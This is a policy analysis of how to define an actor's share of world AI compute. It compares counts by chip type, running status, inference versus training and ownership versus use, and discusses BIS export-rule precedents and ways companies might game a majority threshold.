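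The location of a cluster is also a poor test of whether it can contribute to training. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips spread across several campuses. They considered counting any group of chips that could train a model together as one cluster, whatever the distance, but companies almost never publish the network data this would require, so they limited each cluster to a single campus. They also kept clusters with inadequate networks, because an owner can usually replace the network for 10 to 20 percent of the cluster's total cost. A weak network is therefore a better reason to discount a cluster for the time an upgrade would take than to drop it from the total.

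### Chips designed for one job

Some chips suit training better, and others suit inference better. Google can join up to 256 of its TPU v5e or v6e chips through its fastest links, and about 9,000 of the v5p or v7. The v5e and v6e would therefore naturally be labelled "inference" chips, and the v5p and v7 "training" chips. Amazon named its Inferentia and Trainium chips after the two jobs.

Removing the v5e and v6e would change Google's share dramatically. They supplied 2.57 million of the 3.1 million H100e of TPUs that Epoch had counted by early November 2025:

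(5 − 2.57) / (20 − 2.57) ≈ 0.14

Google's share would fall from 25 to 14 percent, or to 9 percent if the further 0.9 million H100e in the year-end total were all v6e. The hyperscalers' combined share would fall to between 65 and 67 percent. Removing Inferentia would barely change these shares, since Amazon's Inferentia and first-generation Trainium chips together total at most 0.2 million H100e.

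But Google does not use its chips as the labels suggest. It trained Gemini 2.0 on v6e chips and introduced the v7 as an inference chip. If the count also excluded the v7, almost no TPUs would remain and Google's share would be about 8 percent, even though the company trains its frontier models on TPUs. The size of the fast-linked group affects how efficiently a chip trains a very large model, but ordinary data-center networks can connect many groups.

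Nvidia's H20 is better described as an inference chip, since its arithmetic is slow and its memory is fast. It matches the H100 on certain inference work, according to Pilz and colleagues. Excluding the H20s in China, which total 0.22 million H100e, would lower China's share from 5.7 to 4.7 percent. The change is small because H100e counts operations per second, which already discounts the H20 for its weak training performance without needing a separate category.

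Software can also make a chip worse for training than its specifications imply. SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, although the MI300X is faster on paper. AMD's chips make up about 0.46 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100e. If Meta still held 40 percent of AMD's chips, as Epoch AI estimates it did at the end of 2024, removing all AMD chips from the world total would lower Meta's share from 11.5 to about 10 percent. But AMD can improve its software, and a total that excluded its chips would then need revising even if nobody had bought or sold any chips.

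### The five largest frontier developers

The narrowest total counts only the compute that leading developers use. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five American developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. The figures include research, training and inference but exclude chips that a parent company rents to others or uses for other business.

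| Developer, end of 2025 | Million H100e | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million running | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 10.9% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 9.9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7.4% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6.2% | 16% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.8% | 10% |
| Total | 6.13 | | 38% | 100% |

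The same chips give OpenAI about a tenth of running compute but more than a quarter of the narrow total, which is still not a majority. Its share would be 42 percent if its compute were at the top of its interval and every rival's were at the bottom, and 16 percent if the reverse were true.

But half of this total is much easier to reach than half of the world's compute. If the other four developers added no compute, OpenAI would have a majority once it had more than their combined 4.4 million H100e. If it got there by adding new chips to the world's 16 million, it would have just under 24 percent of all running compute. A merger could also create a majority at once. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together would hold 54 percent of the narrow total and 21 percent of running compute.

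Rental deals also have a larger effect on shares. Based on the end-2025 figures, xAI's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic (about 280,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's newer estimate) would raise Anthropic's share of the five's total from 19 to 24 percent and cut xAI's from 10 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

The five developers' relative positions are changing quickly too. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic's share of the narrow total has therefore probably risen since the end of 2025, and OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has probably shrunk.

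Epoch AI chose the five developers partly for convenience. It started with American companies because it knows them better, and says that frontier developers should in principle include the leading Chinese laboratories. If all 1.14 million H100e that Chinese companies bought legally went to frontier work, including them would lower OpenAI's share from 28 to 24 percent. The actual drop would be smaller, because Chinese companies also run recommendation systems and rent out chips. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, but Epoch AI does not know how much compute they use for this.

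The narrow total also leaves out almost 10 million running H100e. Some of this compute runs freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, and some serves smaller developers or runs models for images, biology and robotics. The owners could use many of these chips to train a frontier model, or rent them to someone who would.

### Models on other companies' clouds

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the chips that run the models there could count toward either the developer or the cloud company. Epoch AI assigns them based on how the developer accounts for the sales. Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the compute, so Epoch AI includes that compute in Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for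 the chips, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total.

Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $360 million in 2025 as their cut of these sales. The partners reportedly get half of the gross margin, the revenue left after the cost of running the models. If that margin is 40 to 80 percent, their cut is 20 to 40 percent of sales, which puts sales at $0.9 to $1.8 billion. Epoch uses roughly $1 billion, out of total revenue of $4.5 billion. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, these sales used only about a tenth of its fleet, or 0.12 million H100e.

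Counting Microsoft's chips would increase OpenAI's fleet by up to 0.44 million H100e, or about a quarter. OpenAI's share of the five developers' total would rise from 28 to 33 percent. The narrow total excludes these chips, so it would grow by the same amount as OpenAI's fleet.

Leaving out Anthropic's 0.12 million, to treat the two developers alike, would make less difference and put OpenAI at 29 percent. The case for counting Microsoft's chips, which OpenAI does not control, weakened in April 2026, when the companies renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue.

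### Whether inference belongs in the total

The argument for leaving out inference starts from the fear that one actor will build a far more capable model before anyone else. Chips do not help build that model while they are answering customers' questions. Counting them credits a company for having many users, which is a poor guide to its research.

Removing inference would shrink OpenAI's lead. Half of its compute, about 0.87 million H100e, went to research and training. Anthropic devoted at least 52 percent of its spending to those activities in early 2025 and 66 percent a year later, which implies that it used roughly 0.61 to 0.79 million H100e for them at the end of 2025. Its research compute would be 70 to 90 percent of OpenAI's, compared with 68 percent with inference included. If DeepMind used 1 million H100e for research and Meta's laboratory and xAI each used two-thirds of their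 compute for it, OpenAI would have about 24 percent of the five developers' research total. The two-thirds figure is a guess, since neither company publishes a split.

One objection is that AI does its work during inference. The AI workforce that Hadshar worries about would consist of models running on chips, so a group that controlled most of the world's inference would control most of that workforce even if it never trained another model. People already pay for this work. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from models that cost it $2.4 billion to run for customers.

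Research and inference also overlap. When Anthropic's staff run Claude, the company's model, the chips perform inference, but the Tom's Hardware account of the filing puts that cost under research and development. They do the same when AI agents write code for new experiments and when a model generates synthetic data or attempts the problems used in reinforcement learning. A rule that excluded all inference would leave out part of the work of building the next model, and one that excluded only customers' use would depend on each company's bookkeeping.

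Owners can also reassign chips. If Google gave DeepMind all of its internal compute and left its cloud business unchanged, DeepMind would have about 2.3 million H100e instead of 1.6 million. If Meta gave its laboratory the chips that run recommendations, the laboratory would have about 1.8 million instead of 1 million. Both laboratories would then have more than OpenAI, whose share of the five developers' total would fall from 28 to 23 percent. Both moves would be expensive. Meta's advertising business earns over $200 billion a year, and the company credits AI recommendations with much of a 30 percent rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos.

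A developer that depends on customers for money also can't freely cut them off, because it is bound by contracts and would find it harder to pay for its next chips without the revenue. These constraints matter a good deal in an ordinary year, but less in a race that a company expects to win within months. If they turned away every paying and free user, Anthropic could free as much as a third of its compute and OpenAI about half. A total that counts only research compute therefore leaves out a third to a half of what these developers could use for training in an emergency.

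## Combining the choices and settling on one definition

Anyone who publishes a share of world AI compute has to settle the unit, the categories of chip and the kinds of work together. The next table first shows how each choice alone affects the shares of four actors. It credits the hyperscalers and Google with the chips they own, and OpenAI with the 1.74 million H100e it uses.

The fourth actor is hypothetical and owns 10.4 million H100e, or 52 percent of the reference count, all of it an average mix of merchant chips. Its fleet quadruples each year while the world's triples, the rates Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI and the world in 2025. It owns no consumer chips and uses the same fraction of its running chips for frontier work as the rest of the world. Bold marks shares above half.

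| Count | Five hyperscalers | Google | OpenAI | Imaginary actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference count | **71%** | 25% | 9% | **52%** |
| Blackwells at their 4-bit speed | **68%** | 20% | at least 10% | **57%** |
| Consumer chips added at full speed (13.7 million H100e) | 42% | 15% | 5% | 31% |
| Consumer chips added at a tenth of full speed | **66%** | 23% | 8% | 49% |
| No TPUs or Trainium2 | **62%** | 7% | 12% | **69%** |
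| Only chips sold in the last two years | **72%** | 25% | 9% | **53%** |
| Only running chips (one-quarter lag) | **71%** | 21% | 11% | 48% |
| Only chips that the five frontier developers use | 42% | 26% | 28% | 48% |

Google and OpenAI stay below half in every row. The hyperscalers fall below half in two rows, when gaming cards count at full speed and when the total includes only what the frontier developers use. Their 42 percent in the last row covers only Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because chips in that row are credited to whoever uses them. The imaginary actor loses its majority in four of the seven alternatives.

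### The highest and lowest combinations

Combining the options in the table, and choosing whether to credit owners or users, gives much wider ranges.

| Actor | Lowest share | Count that gives it | Highest share | Count that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 26–30% | merchant chips that frontier developers use, by user | **76–90%** | all chips that frontier developers use, by owner |
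| Google | 0% | the same | up to 34% | the same |
| OpenAI | 5% | all accelerators sold plus consumer chips at full speed | 45–**52%** | merchant chips that frontier developers use, by user |
| Imaginary actor | 26% | running accelerators plus consumer chips at full speed | **71%** | merchant chips sold in the last two years |

OpenAI's highest share is the most surprising, because the company uses only 9 percent of the chips sold. Excluding custom chips removes all of DeepMind's compute (assuming that it uses only TPUs) and most of Anthropic's. OpenAI, Meta's laboratory and xAI are left with 3.36 million H100e. Anthropic rents at most another 0.52 million in merchant chips, since Amazon's two sites for the company supply 0.67 million of its 1.19 million. OpenAI's share is therefore between

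1.74 / 3.88 ≈ 0.45 and 1.74 / 3.36 ≈ 0.52

The same count gives Google nothing. Each exclusion has some argument behind it, but together they remove OpenAI's two closest rivals.

The hyperscalers' share is highest when owners are credited with the chips that the five developers use. Those chips total 6.13 million H100e, of which xAI owns 0.62 million and CoreWeave at most 0.85 million. Unless smaller cloud companies supply much of the rest, the hyperscalers own 76 to 90 percent of the total.

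The effects of separate choices do not add up. For Google, counting consumer chips at full speed takes away 10 points and leaving out custom chips takes away 18. Adding the two losses gives an impossible result:

25 − 10 − 18 = −3 percent

The correct calculation removes 4.9 million H100e of custom chips from the total and adds 13.7 million of consumer chips:

1 / (20 − 4.9 + 13.7) ≈ 0.035

Once TPUs are excluded, Google's share is so small that counting gaming cards can lower it by only about 3 more points. The effect of a choice can even reverse depending on the others. Counting Blackwells at 4 bits lowers the hyperscalers' share from 71 to 68 percent, but if consumer chips are already in the total, it raises their share from 42 to 46 percent. This happens because the hyperscalers own about 60 percent of the Blackwells, which is less than their share of the first total and more than their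 share of the second. The safe method is to apply every choice to the compute, in H100e, and calculate the shares once at the end.

### Matching the total to the danger

If the danger is that one actor builds the strongest model first, the total should measure the compute that developers could put into research and training before the race ends. That includes custom chips, which DeepMind trains on, and chips now used to answer customers or choose advertisements, because their owners can reassign them. Gaming cards should count for almost nothing, as should chips without power if the race would last months. The running-chips row in the first table comes closest to this total, with Google at 21 percent and OpenAI at 11 percent. Each chip should be credited to whoever decides what it computes, which during a rental contract is the user.

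If the concern is that one actor could command the most AI workers, the total should be measured in memory bandwidth, which usually limits how many users a chip can serve. Old chips belong in this total, and consumer chips deserve some weight because a single gaming card can run a useful model. Measuring in bandwidth also makes consumer chips matter more. Counted at a tenth of their bandwidth, the world's desktop gaming cards would add 9 percent to the bandwidth of all AI accelerators. An actor with 52 percent of the accelerators' bandwidth would then have 48 percent of the total.

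The third danger is that an actor denies compute to others. Here ownership matters more than use, because an owner can refuse to renew a contract. A chip in a warehouse counts in full, since nobody else can use it.

A share of the existing stock also gives a late warning of this danger. If the world's stock multiplies by g in a year, an actor that starts with nothing and buys a fraction b of the new chips ends the year with the share

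s = b × (1 − 1/g)

With g = 3, an actor that bought half of all new chips would own a third of the stock. It would have to buy three-quarters of them to own half the stock. A limit meant to prevent hoarding should therefore apply to each year's sales as well as to the stock.

### What outsiders can check

Sales of merchant accelerators are the easiest part of the total to verify, because chipmakers report revenue and occasionally disclose shipments. Estimates of custom chips are less reliable, as Epoch AI's correction for Trainium2 shows. Power use and satellite images give some evidence of which chips are running. Consumer chips are harder to count, with plausible totals from 5 to 33 million H100e. The split between training and inference is the hardest to verify, because only the developers know it and each records it differently.

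Ownership is less simple than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria. Joint ownership complicates some of xAI's sites and will complicate Meta's planned Hyperion site. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again, so one chip can have an owner, an intermediary and a user.

A regulator with legal powers could estimate the total better than outsiders can, by requiring companies to report chips by site and having laboratories test chips instead of relying on published specifications. American export rules have used both methods. The split between training and other uses would still be hard to audit, which is a strong reason to keep it out of a legal definition, even where it would best match the danger.

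### Legal limits on shares of compute

The closest legal precedents come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules. Its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 allowed a trusted company with the highest status to place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and 18 partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

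These percentages were shares of the company's own fleet, which BIS defined as the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all chips in the top export-control tier, 3A090.a, that belonged to the company and all its parents and subsidiaries. BIS also required a report every six months covering chips not yet installed and chips lost through failure, damage or resale. If all of Google's 5 million H100e had qualified, Google could have placed 350,000 in one country outside the partner group.

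In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS recognized that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them. It chose ownership and assigned the application to whoever owned the chips. It also kept the trusted companies' chips separate from its country quotas, so no chip counted against two limits.

Each country's quota was fixed at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is 0.25 percent of the reference count but 0.16 percent of the 32 million H100e sold by mid-2026, so a fixed quota becomes a smaller share of the world total as that total grows. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about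 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no license and did not count against a country's limit. Thirty buyers in one country, each ordering 1,700, would have obtained more than the whole quota.

These limits never took practical effect. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, but left it on the books without enforcing it. A November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

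A second precedent limits exports relative to domestic sales. In January 2026, BIS began to review exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To get a license, a company must show that the TPP it exports to China and Macau is less than 50 percent of the TPP it ships to American customers for use in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the limit applies separately to each product and that companies may measure it in units or in performance. Both measures give the same result because every unit of a product has the same TPP.

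The 50 percent in this rule is not a share of a whole. If American customers receive U and China receives half as much, China's fraction of what the two receive together is

0.5U / (U + 0.5U) = 1/3

A company could ship 40 percent of a chip's output to American customers, 20 percent to China and 40 percent elsewhere, and stay within the condition's ratio. Morgan Lewis describes the condition as ensuring that at least half of a product's supply serves the American market, but that holds only if other countries buy little.

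The choice of total determines how much the rule permits. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia has sold 2 million H200s. If 85 percent went to American customers, China could buy up to half that number, or 850,000. If these were added to the chips already sold, they would raise Chinese companies' share of the reference count from 5.7 to 9.5 percent. The cap would be about nine times as large if it were half of all American-owned AI compute, since the largest American owners together hold about 15.7 million H100e. American purchases of the H200 have largely stopped growing, so past sales now determine most of the cap.

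| Rule | Limit | What it measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework, companies | 50%, 25% and 7% | a trusted company's TPP placed abroad | TPP of all top-tier chips the company's group owns |
| Diffusion Framework, countries | 790 million TPP | exports to one country | none |
| China rule, January 2026 | 50% | TPP of a product sent to China and Macau | TPP of the same product shipped for American use |
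| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | compute that a data center provides to Chinese and certain other companies | none |

The last rule is a useful precedent for counting compute by who uses it, although it sets no share. It requires a license for chips bound for a data center that provides more compute than the limit, about 750 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. It counts linked sites together.

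None of the four rules uses a world total. The two that set a share divide by the size of the regulated company's own fleet or its own sales, which the company knows. A majority threshold would be harder to administer, because no company can certify how many chips its rivals have. A regulator would have to publish the total, much as BIS published a dashboard of TPP licensed to date for the country quotas.

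### How to game a definition

The larger an actor's lead over everyone else combined, the more it must manipulate the count to escape a majority. The imaginary actor has 10.4 million H100e and everyone else has 9.6 million, so its lead is 0.8 million. Its share would fall to exactly half if the count included another 0.8 million H100e of other people's compute or left out 0.8 million of its own. It would need to move only 0.4 million of its own to someone else's account, because each chip moved lowers its total and raises everyone else's.

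The easiest way for an actor to add other people's compute to the world total, and so reduce its own share, is to get the minimum performance lowered. About 15 million gaming cards as fast as an RTX 3060 equal 0.8 million H100e, as do 40 million laptops or phones at Microsoft's Copilot+ standard. The actor doesn't have to buy any of these devices, only persuade the people who write the definition to count every device that can run AI. A critic can shrink the total, and so raise the actor's share, by demanding a high minimum cluster size. A fixed minimum, with a small stated weight for anything outside data centers, limits both tactics.

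If the total covers only training, relabeling is enough. Suppose a developer has 3.5 of the world's 6 million H100e of training compute. Its lead is 1 million, so it needs to reclassify that much as inference:

(3.5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.5

It would not have to lie, because generating synthetic data and attempting reinforcement-learning problems are technically inference. Existing rules show how much can depend on such labels. The Diffusion Framework let trusted companies fine-tune a controlled model abroad as long as the work took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the remote-access rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", though the same chips can usually run or train language models. Counting chips by what they could do, rather than what they are doing, removes the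 incentive to relabel work.

Leaving chips uninstalled works the same way when only running chips count. An actor with 9 of 17 million running H100e could leave 1 million uninstalled and report exactly half. The remedy is to collect figures for both running and uninstalled chips, as BIS planned to do when it asked for the number of chips transferred but not yet installed.

Spreading ownership among affiliates is the most efficient method, since it needs only half as much compute. The imaginary actor could move 0.4 million H100e, somewhat more than xAI's Colossus 1, into a company that it controls but that the rule treats as separate. The Diffusion Framework prevented the simplest version of this by counting parents and subsidiaries together. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which BIS soon suspended until November 10, 2026, extends some export restrictions to any company in which one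 or more restricted parties hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent. A 50 percent test still would not cover an actor that owns 49 percent of a company and has a contract for all its compute.

The November 2026 rule goes further by covering access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it applies to compute provided through an intermediary, and to chips already installed in a data center if their use later changes. A majority rule could borrow this approach and credit an actor with every chip that it or its affiliates own or have the right to use. The same chip could then count toward both Microsoft's and OpenAI's shares, so the shares of different companies could add up to more than 100 percent. This is not a problem as long as each chip counts once for each actor and once in the total.

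### Three forms of rule

A single fixed definition is the easiest to enforce because a company can work out where it stands and a court can check the calculation. The best candidate is all accelerators sold for data centers, including custom ones, measured in peak 8-bit operations, counting affiliates together and including chips regardless of the work they do. It has the best supporting evidence, and it blocks three of the four ways of gaming the threshold, which are padding the total with low-grade devices, relabeling training and leaving chips uninstalled. Crediting each actor with the chips it has the right to use blocks much of the fourth.

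A fixed definition has two main weaknesses. The first is that chips change, and an 8-bit count will become less useful if developers adopt 4-bit training. The second is that small errors can have legal consequences. The uncertainty about Google's TPUs alone is larger than the imaginary actor's lead, so even a precise definition could give the wrong result at 52 percent.

Reporting a range shows that uncertainty. A range can be enough to decide Google's case, because no reasonable count puts the company near half. For the imaginary actor, the first table gives 48 to 57 percent even without its three most extreme rows (consumer chips at full speed, no custom chips, and frontier developers only). The actor would cite 48 percent, its critics would cite 57 percent, and a regulator would have no rule for deciding between them. Whoever picks the definitions also decides how wide the range is. A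 range is therefore better suited to a research institute's work than to a statute.

The third form is a warning that applies when an actor passes half under several definitions announced in advance. There could be one definition for each danger: all accelerators sold, running accelerators, and the bandwidth of running accelerators plus consumer cards counted at a tenth of their speed. If its chips have average bandwidth, the imaginary actor has 52, 48 and 44 percent of these totals. It passes half only under the first definition, which might justify a request for detailed records but no stronger step.

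Requiring more definitions to agree delays the warning. At its assumed rate of growth, the imaginary actor would pass half of running chips about six weeks after reaching 52 percent of chips sold, and half of the bandwidth total after about four months. A rule that requires two of the three definitions to agree therefore adds little delay, while one that requires all three could use up much of the time available to respond.

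Using several definitions makes the threshold harder to manipulate than using one. Leaving chips in a warehouse lowers an actor's share of running compute but not its share of chips sold, and a lower weight for gaming cards affects only the bandwidth total. But agreement among the definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three depend heavily on the same sales estimates. An error in Nvidia's or Google's numbers could put an actor over several thresholds at once. The public would also find three percentages harder to follow than one.

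The warning is the best of the three for monitoring, and a fixed definition is better for legal duties, such as a ban on buying more chips. The two can be combined by having a warning trigger an audit under the fixed definition. The data would have to arrive more often than under the Diffusion Framework, because an actor whose compute quadruples each year while the world's triples could go from 48 percent of the total in one six-monthly report to 55 percent in the next.
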